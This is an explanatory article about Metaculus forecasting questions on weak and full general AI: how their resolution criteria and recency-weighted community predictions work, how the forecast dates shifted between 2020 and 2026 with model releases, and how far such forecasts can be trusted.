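# Metaculus forecasts of general AI and Anthony Aguirre's use of them

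## Metaculus and its questions about general AI

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and software combines their forecasts into one. Several of its questions are about when artificial intelligence will reach a general, roughly human level. This level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Between 2020 and 2023, users' forecast dates for two of these questions moved earlier by years to decades. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the site, cited such dates in successive versions of *Keep the Future Human*, his essay arguing for holding off on AGI.

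Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who has worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. In the mid-2010s he, the physicist Max Tegmark and a few others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies in a safer direction. He is now its executive director. Metaculus says it began with Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. A copy of its Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki adds a third founder, Max Wainwright, and gives a launch date of 2015. Aguirre told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he started the site alongside the institute because anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what might happen and what different choices would lead to. He also wanted a way to find people who predict well. He recalled that AGI looked decades away at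 the time, and that some people thought it was centuries away.

### From many forecasts to one date

Metaculus users state probabilities directly, instead of buying and selling shares in an outcome as they would in a betting market, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcome is clear. A user enters a single probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over dates for a question about when something will happen. Sliders set where the distribution's curve peaks and how far it spreads, and a user can blend up to five curves. Somebody who thinks that general AI will either come soon or stall for decades can therefore enter a distribution with two peaks.

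Metaculus merges the individual curves into a community prediction, which is also a curve, though people who quote it usually give only a date or two. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the middle 50% range runs from the date when that chance is 25% to the date when it is 75%. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the median date was 2 May 2027, but the middle 50% range ran from 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030. The community gave a 25% chance that the event would come after May 2030, including a 1.5% chance that it would come after the year 2200, where the scale ends.

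Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. According to its documentation, it keeps only each user's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and assigns the nth forecast a weight of e^√n. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), a paper that compares AI forecasts with those of human crowds, includes the same formula but describes n as counting one user's successive forecasts rather than forecasts from different users.

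To see what the weights do, suppose four people have made forecasts and two more then add theirs. To keep the arithmetic short, each person names a single date instead of drawing a curve.

| Forecast | Date named | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2050 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2040 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2045 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2042 | 7.4 |
| 5 (new) | 2034 | 9.4 |
| 6 (new) | 2032 | 11.6 |

The first four forecasts have a total weight of 19.9. The median is the date at which the sum of the weights, added from the earliest forecast onward, passes half the total, here about 9.9. The forecast of 2040 contributes 4.1, and 2042 brings the sum to 11.5, so the median is 2042. With the two newcomers, the total rises to 40.8 and half of it to 20.4. Now 2032 contributes 11.6 and 2034 brings the sum to 20.9, so the median is 2034. It has moved eight years earlier even though none of the first four people changed their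 forecast. If every forecast had counted equally, the median would have moved from the middle of 2043 to 2041.

Metaculus also gives a rule of thumb that about √n of a question's n forecasters need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. The formula supports this. Going m places back from the newest forecast lowers the square root in the exponent by roughly m/(2√n), so the weight shrinks by a factor of e for every 2√n places. On a question with many forecasters, √n newcomers therefore hold about 1 − e^(−1/2) of the total weight, or 39%. (When ten people join a hundred, the exact figure is about 42%.) If each person again names one date, and all the newcomers name dates earlier than almost everyone else's, the median moves to a date with only about a sixth of the older weight before it, well outside the old middle 50% range. That is close to the largest effect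 √n people can have. Real newcomers disagree with each other and spread their probability over many years, so they will usually move the date by less.

The effect is larger on a popular question. By late 2025 about 1,700 people had forecast on the question about "weakly general AI". If all of those forecasts still stood, the newest 55 or so would hold half of the weight, and the newest 230 would hold 95%. The community prediction therefore reflects the views of recent forecasters much more than those of all 1,700. One advantage is that a forecast someone entered in 2020 and forgot barely counts, but the predicted date can also jump because different people have forecast recently.

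Metaculus also tries to limit stale forecasts by withdrawing them after a set time. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. This has little effect on the weak question, which runs from 2020 to 2200, because a forecast can stand for 18 years without renewal.

In *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, recomputed the community prediction with one user left out at a time to see how much each person affected it. Bosse measured the effect on the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the score by no more than 2%, but a single person could sometimes improve or worsen it by 5 to 10%, even with over a hundred forecasters on a question. Bosse called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy"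 but said it works well and is hard to beat. Users also seemed to forecast closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. They can see it while they forecast, except during an opening period when the site hides it, so the forecasts are not independent.

Older articles sometimes quote a different number, the "Metaculus Prediction". The site computed it with a proprietary model that gave more weight to users with good records, and retired it in November 2024.

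### The weak question

Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written tests that determine when the question has an answer. The background text on a question page is only context, so a forecast about "general AI" is strictly a forecast about the tests listed for that question.

The weak question opened on 18 January 2020. In its early wording on Metaculus, it asks for a single unified software system that can do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

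- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest of this sort, and its silver prize was for conversation in text.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande data set. A Winograd schema is a short passage with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to pin down. If the lamp would not fit in the crate because it was too small, which of them was too small?
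- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system may have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, although other mathematics problems are allowed.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

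The system must also be "unified", meaning that its parts work together closely enough that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a collection of separate specialised programs, one for each of the four tests.

A public demonstration can settle the question, as can a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. The answer is the date when someone first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if people only later judge that it qualifies. The answer could therefore be a date that has already passed.

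### The full question

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, opened the full question in August 2020. Its title, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, differs from the weak question's only in omitting the word "weakly". Its tests are much harder. They consist of tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, whereas a typical graduate would find the weak question's tasks easy.

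The Turing test here lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It is adversarial, meaning that the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions and try to identify the machine. A chatbot that relies on small talk and changes of subject might pass a short, friendly test but would have much more trouble with this one.

Metaculus's other three tests cover robotics, broad knowledge and programming. In the robotics test, the system has to assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people, given suitable robotic hardware. The criteria give a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 as an example, and one demonstration is enough. The knowledge test is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that range from law to abstract algebra. The system needs at least 75% in every subject and an average of 90%. In the programming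 test, it has to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding exercises, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

The full question also has a "unified" clause. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or identify objects and report progress while it builds the model car. The car is the only test in either question that requires physical work. Even if an AI outperformed every expert at desk work, the full question would stay open until someone connected the AI to a capable enough robot and showed the result.

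### The parity question, and who wrote what

The parity question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, opened on 1 December 2016, before the other two. Unlike them, it is a yes-or-no question, so its community prediction is a probability rather than a date.

The test is an exam, with no robot or video game involved. Over two hours, three expert interviewers ask a machine and three graduate students the same questions. The students come from top-25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. According to Metaculus, the interviewers choose questions "designed to advantage" the students, and everyone has full access to the internet. To pass, the machine must outscore at least two of the three students.

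This question also shows how a median can hide disagreement. In a snapshot from around September 2024, with 1,386 forecasters, the median forecast was 97.5% while the mean was 83.2%. A gap that large requires a sizeable minority with much lower probabilities. How far below the others they are barely affects the median, which limits the influence of both cranks and serious dissenters.

Metaculus lists the author of both the weak question and the parity question only as "Anthony". This is probably Aguirre, who shares the first name and helped found the site, but the listing does not prove it. Under Metaculus's general rules, only administrators resolve questions. Under the early text of the weak question, however, any dispute goes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. If the author is Aguirre, someone who has cited these forecasts in a public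 argument about AGI would have one of the three votes and choose the other two voters.

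## How the forecast dates moved from 2020 to 2026

Forecasters now give much earlier dates for both the weak and the full question than they did in 2020, but the dates have not moved steadily. The weak date moved earlier in 2020. Both dates drifted later through 2021, moved sharply earlier in 2022 and early 2023, drifted later again in 2025, and then moved earlier in the second half of 2026. People who quoted the dates often wrote only that Metaculus expected AGI in a certain year, without saying which question they meant, even though the two medians have been almost 15 years apart.

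The first table covers the period up to mid-2023. "Years away" is the number of years from the date of the forecast to the median date. Where only a year is known, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Date of forecast | Weak: median | Years away | Full: median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | not yet open | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | – | – |
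| Early April 2022 | October 2042 | 20.5 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | – | – |
| 19–20 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 | 2045 | 23 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 6 | 2040 | 18 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 5 | – | – |
| 24 March 2023 | 2025 | just over 2 | about 2033 | about 10 |
| By 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | October 2031 | 8 |

### Telling the two questions apart

*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 article on the AI news site The Decoder, reported a weak date of January 2026 and a full date of October 2031. It gave the dates from about a year earlier as October 2042 and mid-2057. It also put the weak date at 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had made a forecast. The article was out by 18 July 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it. The 2042 and 2057 dates cannot be from July 2022, because both medians had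 dropped well below them by late April of that year. They fit early April 2022, just before the medians fell fastest.

On 12 April 2022, Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reported that the Metaculus forecast for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Leong called the target simply AGI, but the previous date, 2042, matches the weak question. A week later, New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) relayed the next revision of the weak question's forecast, which the blogger Scott Alexander had reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The full question's forecast was still much later. On 20 April, a reply to the forum post *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave its median as 2045, with a middle 50% range from 2032 to 2067.

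The figures for 31 October 2022 come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. One team wrote in its notes that the Metaculus date for the weak question had moved six years closer that year. It also wrote that a Metaculus date had dropped by 15 years, to 2042, which fits the full question's earlier date of 2057. The same notes give 60% for the parity question, which reached 97.5% by about September 2024.

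### The releases and the falls

People often attribute each fall to a famous release: the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and its more capable successor GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A chart in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), an annual research report by the investment firm ARK Invest, makes the match look very neat. It shows the expected wait for general AI dropping from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8, and marks those three releases and Google's conversational model LaMDA 2 along the way.

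Part of ARK's chart cannot show forecasts on the full question, because Barnett did not open that question until August 2020. The chart gives an average of 80 years for the period before GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. In a note on the chart, ARK says it derived some of its estimates from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. In early 2020 the forecast date on the weak question was only about 30 years away, so the 80 years must be ARK's own conversion. The chart's figure of 18 years does match a forecast on the full question, but that forecast had already reached 18 years on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

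GPT-3 more plausibly explains the first fall of the weak date, from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 in August. The timing fits, but there were so few forecasters that a handful of newcomers could have moved the median a long way. By October 2021 the weak date had risen back to 2047, although GPT-3 was no less capable than a year earlier. Readers of Leong's 2022 post wondered whether forecasters had been waiting for a GPT-4 that did not come. Nobody can measure GPT-3's effect on the full question, because that question has no forecasts from before GPT-3's release.

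The forecast date for the full question also moved later during 2021. On 24 March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported the forecasts in its title, and the discussion that followed included a plot of the full question's past medians. One participant saw the date rise throughout 2021 and then drop sharply, and asked why the turn seemed to come in December 2021, before the well-known models of 2022. Another replied that the data were too noisy to pin the turn to a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. The same person suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a possible influence. The technique was beginning to attract attention around then.

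In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives an often-repeated figure for the Metaculus median for AGI in 2020, which it puts at 50 years away, or about 2070. The plot suggests a nearer date. On the straight line that Leong's readers fitted to the full question, the forecast date fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and would have equaled the day of the forecast in October 2025. Traced back to August 2020, the line gives 2025.8 + 5.5 × 5.1, or about 2054, which was 33 years away. A caption in the 80,000 Hours article calls the 50 years a mean, which may explain the difference, because a few very late dates can pull a mean far beyond the median.

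Leong's readers drew the line to project when the median forecast date would meet the current date. When they used only the medians from 2022 onward, the slope steepened to 16 years per year and the projected meeting date moved to October 31, 2023. One of them remarked that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. Both projected dates passed, and at the end of October 2025 the full question's median was still more than seven years away.

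### Spring 2022

The steepest fall came when AI companies were publishing one notable model after another. On 29 March 2022 DeepMind described Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed much larger ones because it had trained on more text. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 4 April. OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 two days later, and DeepMind introduced Flamingo, which answers questions about pictures, at the end of the month. On 12 May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

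The weak date had already moved from 2042 to 2033 by 19 April, before Gato appeared, so Gato cannot explain that shift. It may well explain some of the later movement. One forecaster on the weak question wrote that they had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system, as the question requires. Gato combined the two, and the forecaster moved their date from 2034 to 2026. The tournament team in Hadshar's post also named Gato among the models that had surprised the Metaculus community. These accounts are better evidence of a cause than timing is, because they give a reason that connects the model to the question's tests, but they cover only a few people.

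Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, also reports that the forecast date moved about a decade earlier in the spring of 2022, and connects this with AI breakthroughs that came faster than many people had expected. This is consistent with the full question's forecast, which moved from mid-2057 to 2045 by 20 April.

The fall also surprised people who were trying to predict the forecast itself. In July 2020 Metaculus asked its users what date top forecasters would give, as of 1 July 2022, for the first AGI. This question opened more than five weeks before the full question existed, so it almost certainly concerned the weak one. The 81 participants could revise their answers until 26 April 2022, when the fall was well under way. Their final median was May 2035, with a middle 50% range from May 2031 to October 2040. The correct answer was June 2030.

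New models came out that April, but the number of forecasters also grew. A reader of Leong's 2022 post counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month earlier, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or people with shorter timelines had joined. Under the recency weighting that Metaculus describes, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts hold nearly nine tenths of the total weight. If those 70 all came from newcomers, they could have produced the whole fall in the median. Another reader suspected that excitement and alarm on forums and blogs had brought them in. The newcomers may still have been right about the models, but if they produced the fall, it would be a poor measure of how much the models had changed anyone's mind.

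### How much was left for ChatGPT and GPT-4

Most of the shift to earlier dates that people associate with ChatGPT happened before its release. Between early April 2022 and mid-2023, the forecast date for full general AI moved about 26 years earlier, from mid-2057 to October 2031. About 17 years of that shift, or two thirds, had happened by 31 October 2022. The forecast date for weak general AI moved about 17 years earlier over the same period, and more than four fifths of that shift happened before ChatGPT's release.

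The weak date did not jump when ChatGPT appeared either. It was somewhere in 2028 at the end of October 2022, and New Savanna recorded it as 30 October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after the release. By 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out, it had moved earlier, to 2025.

The forecast date for the full question, which had more room to fall, moved from 2040 to about 2033 in the five months that included both releases. The readings are too far apart to show how much of the change came from each. Forecasters can also change their predictions before a release they expect. The tournament team was already citing rumours about GPT-4 in 2022, so some of GPT-4's effect may have come before its release.

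The timing therefore rules out the simplest version of the common account, that ChatGPT started the sharp shift to earlier dates. But timing alone can't distinguish the effects of models released within weeks of each other, or the effects of the models from those of the publicity around them.

### Two years away for three years

The weak date stopped falling for a long time after mid-2023. The full date kept falling, from October 2031 to April 2030 around the start of 2025, and then it too moved later. The next table adds the middle 50% range where it is known. Several of the saved pages are undated, so their place in time is approximate.

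| Date of forecast | Weak: median (middle 50%) | Years away | Full: median (middle 50%) | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | 1.9 | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | 5 |
| Mid-2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | 1.8 | – | – |
| Late summer 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | 1.6 | – | – |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 2.0 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | 7.6 |
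| 15 March 2026 | – | – | Sep 2032 | 6.5 |
| About June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | 2.0 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | 6.7 |
| Between June and November 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | about 1 | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | about 4 |
| 10 November to 5 December 2026 | – | – | 15 Apr 2030 | 3.4 |

In March 2023, the forecast date for weak general AI on Metaculus was a little over two years away. It was 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025 and 23 June 2028 in about June 2026, still about two years away each time. Over more than three years, the forecast date had moved about three years later.

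Some of this drift can happen without bad news about AI. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus users gave the weak question's event a 25% chance of happening by 10 September 2025, a 50% chance by December 2026, and a 75% chance by October 2029. Suppose 10 September 2025 passes without a qualifying system, and users rule out the dates that have passed but otherwise leave their forecasts unchanged. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance, which is the expired 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. The median therefore moves from December 2026 to roughly early 2028.

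The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027 in late summer 2025 and 17 October 2027 at the end of October. That date had moved later by less than the passing of time alone could have moved it. The comparison is rough because old forecasts can stand for years, and forecasters need not rule out past dates, which could still turn out to be the answer.

Metaculus's median forecast for the full question moved more abruptly, from 4 April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 by the end of October. The date by which forecasters gave the event a 25% chance moved from October 2026 to October 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

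FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the published timelines of well-known individual researchers and company leaders for AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2025 to 2026, several of them also moved to later dates, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 then moved to an earlier date. FutureSearch links this shift to rapid progress at Anthropic.

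Unlike these forecasts, the Metaculus medians kept moving later. The full question's median date was September 2032 in mid-March 2026, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki, and February 2033 in about June. The full question's robotics test, which involves assembling a model car, might explain some of the difference, since FutureSearch's comparison covers only mental work. But the weak question has no robotics test, and its date also kept moving later until about June.

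### The fall in late 2026

Between June and November, Metaculus users brought the weak date forward by more than nine months, to 3 September 2027, and the full date by more than two years, to 8 November 2030. The weak question's median was clearly less than a year and a half away for the first time in over three years.

Forecasters mostly came to see a long delay as less likely, so the late end of each range moved much further than the early end. On the full question, the date by which they gave a 75% chance of general AI came forward by almost five years, from June 2041 to October 2036, while the 25% date moved by one year. On the weak question, the 75% date moved by more than two years and the 25% date by seven weeks.

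The full date has since moved earlier again, to 15 April 2030 in a copy of the Metaculus page that links to a blog post of 10 November 2026. That is only 11 days later than the median from early 2025, although in between the forecast was about three years later. Between early 2025 and the date of that copy, the implied wait shrank from about five years to less than three and a half.

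## How much the forecast dates can show

### Whether the tests capture AGI

A system that passes the tests in a Metaculus question might not be AGI. Most of the tests are short tasks, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers because it loses track of work that lasts for days. Developers could also build something that most people would call AGI while the question stayed open because nobody had put the system through every test.

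The weak question seems to be heading for this second outcome. AI systems reached the required scores on two of its four tests in 2023. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, according to OpenAI's technical report from March of that year, and the question requires about 600. GPT-4 also scored 87.5% on the Winogrande common-sense test, just short of the required 90%, and Google's PaLM 2 scored 90.9% two months later. However, the question also requires that the system have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A leading model has probably trained on more than that, and companies rarely publish what they train on.

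The video game test is harder to judge. Specialised programs explored the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but they needed far more than the permitted 100 hours of play. In September 2026 a video appeared that showed OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra playing the game. It is doubtful that this meets the terms, because a recording of one session does not show how much the model had practised or what help it had. Results in other games suggest that the test is at least within reach. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of ten predictions for the year, reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours of play. The forecaster had predicted that no AI would play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old in 2026 without special tuning, and by August considered this wrong.

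People disagree most about the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. One participant in a forum discussion of that result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, conceded that it met Alan Turing's standard, which also specified five minutes of questioning. He or she still saw value in the stricter kind of test found on Metaculus.

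*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this is the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. The Loebner Prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended, so Metaculus resolved its 2021 question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". A judge can also unmask most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because developers train them to refuse. To pass, a developer would have to build a system that hides such signs, and there is little commercial reason to do so. Even so, the community prediction from 791 people on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* stood at 60% when forecasting closed.

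All four abilities must also belong to one unified system, which matters because companies' best results now come from several models. After the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. For the Turing test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model.

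In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed the weak question as open, with a median of September 2027. That date is a poor guide to when AI gains any single ability. AI reached the required SAT score more than four years before the median, and later solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The remaining wait depends largely on whether someone builds, tests and documents a system that fits the question's terms.

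It is unclear how many forecasters have these details in mind. Some do, including a trader on Manifold, a play-money betting site, who bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the video game and the unified system. Other forecasters seem to be picturing something much more powerful. On a separate Metaculus question about American employment five years after AGI, the median forecast was that 39.7% of the population would have jobs, compared with about 60% today. An AI's ability to assemble a model car does not imply job losses on that scale. Only 28 people answered, so this is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that some users take "AGI" to mean more than passing a list of tests.

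If so, the median blends forecasts of two different events in unknown proportions, and reading the date literally could be seriously misleading. Comparisons over time are less affected as long as the proportions stay roughly constant, because a move from 2057 to 2031 would then still reflect a real change in expectations. In spring 2022, however, many new forecasters arrived within weeks, and they may have read the question differently from those already there.

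### The record on AI questions

Thousands of Metaculus forecasts can now be checked, though few of them resemble a forecast of AGI. In 2021 an analyst gathered all 259 AI questions then on the site. To avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, the analyst used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

The clearest results came from 41 resolved yes-or-no questions, mostly on whether some development would happen by a certain date. The median probabilities add up to 17.5 expected developments, and 11 happened. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But the questions were not independent, since a slow year for AI affects many of them at once. The forecasters also disagreed, and the probabilities from the more sceptical quarter add up to 13.7, which would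 make 11 or fewer unremarkable.

Questions about dates pointed weakly in the same direction. Metaculus users had given 11 developments at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Together, those forecasts implied that about six to eight would have happened, but four had. According to comments on the question, a fifth perhaps should have counted too. Forecasts on questions with a numerical answer did not lean towards fast or slow progress, with eight of the 16 answers on each side of the forecast. But the forecasters were far too confident. Only two of the 16 answers fell within the forecast's middle 50% range, where about half should have been. Both were counts of papers published on a topic.

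The analyst called this weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon. A later tally raises the more basic question of whether the community prediction on AI carried much information at all. A year before the answers were known, its Brier score averaged 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On 334 questions about all subjects, it scored a much better 0.145. The site's since-retired Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same 13 AI questions, so the forecasts contained useful information that the community prediction, a simpler median, did not capture. Thirteen questions are too few to support firm conclusions either way.

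More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The public and the superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, mostly about geopolitics) underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

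Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, but they could still be too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, predicted progress somewhere between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued.

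Todd did not score Metaculus, but over much of the same period, while AI was beating most people's expectations, its users delayed their date for the full question by about three years. They reversed this only in the second half of 2026. However, Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Someone who thinks of AGI mainly as a replacement for workers could have followed the same events and seen less reason to expect it soon.

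The two sets of results come from different periods, forecasters and kinds of question, so they can't be combined into a correction for an AGI date. Skill on either set also may not carry over to AGI forecasts. The yes-or-no questions in the 2021 analysis were open for less than a year, and half for 77 days or less. A forecaster who extends a trend line by a few months will usually not be far wrong, but over ten years, small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to very different dates. Forecasters on short questions also find out quickly when they are wrong, whereas nobody has yet had feedback on a forecast of AGI. The arrival of AGI will be a single event, and even a perfect forecaster could miss it by years.

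There is little evidence on how accurate the long-range forecasts are. In the later tally, the community prediction across all subjects scored a respectable 0.133 three years before resolution, but 0.278 five years before, on only eight questions. The weak question's median was once 18 October 2025, according to Manifold, and that date passed with the question still open. A single miss like this means little, since half of all events should come after their median date.

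The forecasts are rough averages of what interested and fairly well-informed people think. They are still probably better than chance for judging whether AGI is more likely in ten years or in fifty, but nothing in the record supports treating them as accurate to the nearest year.

### Revisions that mostly go one way

Between early 2022 and mid-2023, almost every large revision moved the forecast date for AGI earlier. This pattern itself looks like a mistake, because if forecasters could tell that next year's forecast would be earlier, they should have moved their current one already.

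Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks there is a 25% chance that some company will release a surprisingly capable system within a year. If that happens, the forecast will rise to 60%; otherwise, it will fall to 20%. The forecaster will then get more news in the second year.

| First year | Chance | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising system | 25% | 60% | 80% or 40%, equally likely |
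| No such system | 75% | 20% | 50% (a quarter of the time) or 10% (three quarters) |

The average forecast after one year is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, which is 30%. In the second year, the 80% and 40% forecasts average 60%, and the 50% and 10% forecasts have a weighted average of 20%, so the overall average is still 30%. The average must stay at 30% because, if it came to 40%, the forecaster would already expect the evidence to favour AGI by 2035, and 30% would be too low today.

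Forecasts can still move under this rule, and they need not rise as often as they fall. In the example, small drops are three times as likely as big jumps in the first year. But the rule does limit how often big jumps happen. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% can reach 60% at most half the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 30%.

The same arithmetic weakens the case that some famous revisions show bad reasoning. The parity question rose from 60% in October 2022 to 97.5% about two years later. A coherent forecaster could make such a move up to 62% of the time (60 divided by 97.5). In April 2022, forecasters on the full question gave about a 25% chance of general AI by 2032. By July 2023 they gave about 50% for roughly the same date, a rise that could happen up to half of the time. The median had begun to fall before 20 April 2022, so the full rise may have been larger.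 If the earlier forecast had put the chance at only 10%, the limit for the whole move would be one in five, which would make it a notable surprise but not proof of bad reasoning.

The argument is harder to apply to Metaculus for two reasons. First, the rule concerns the probability of a fixed event, but most people follow the median date. That date moves later whenever a year passes without major news, so a coherent forecaster should expect many small delays and an occasional large jump to an earlier date. Second, the community prediction combines many people's forecasts, so it can move because newcomers join, even if every forecaster is coherent.

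Forecasters may have been slow to update, or AI may have kept surprising them. If they were slow, each revision should make another in the same direction more likely, which is a pattern an observer could exploit. People who tried mostly failed. Users who tried to predict the forecast itself expected too small a fall, and the trend lines that Leong's readers drew in 2023 implied one that was far too large.

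The later drift also counts against slow updating as a full explanation. Anyone who bet in early 2025 on further falls would have lost, because the full question's date moved further away during 2025 and had only returned to its starting point by late 2026. This reversal looks more like a crowd reacting strongly to recent news in both directions than one that always updates slowly. The passing of time explains some of the delay, but it probably doesn't explain a slip of three years within one year.

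A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it is, even for careful forecasters, to separate the two explanations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responded with a large revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explained that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by then.

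The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of this surprise was avoidable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. He also worried that some were now going too far. If he is right, the same forecasters can be too slow for months and then overshoot, and a graph of their dates would not show which was happening at a given time.

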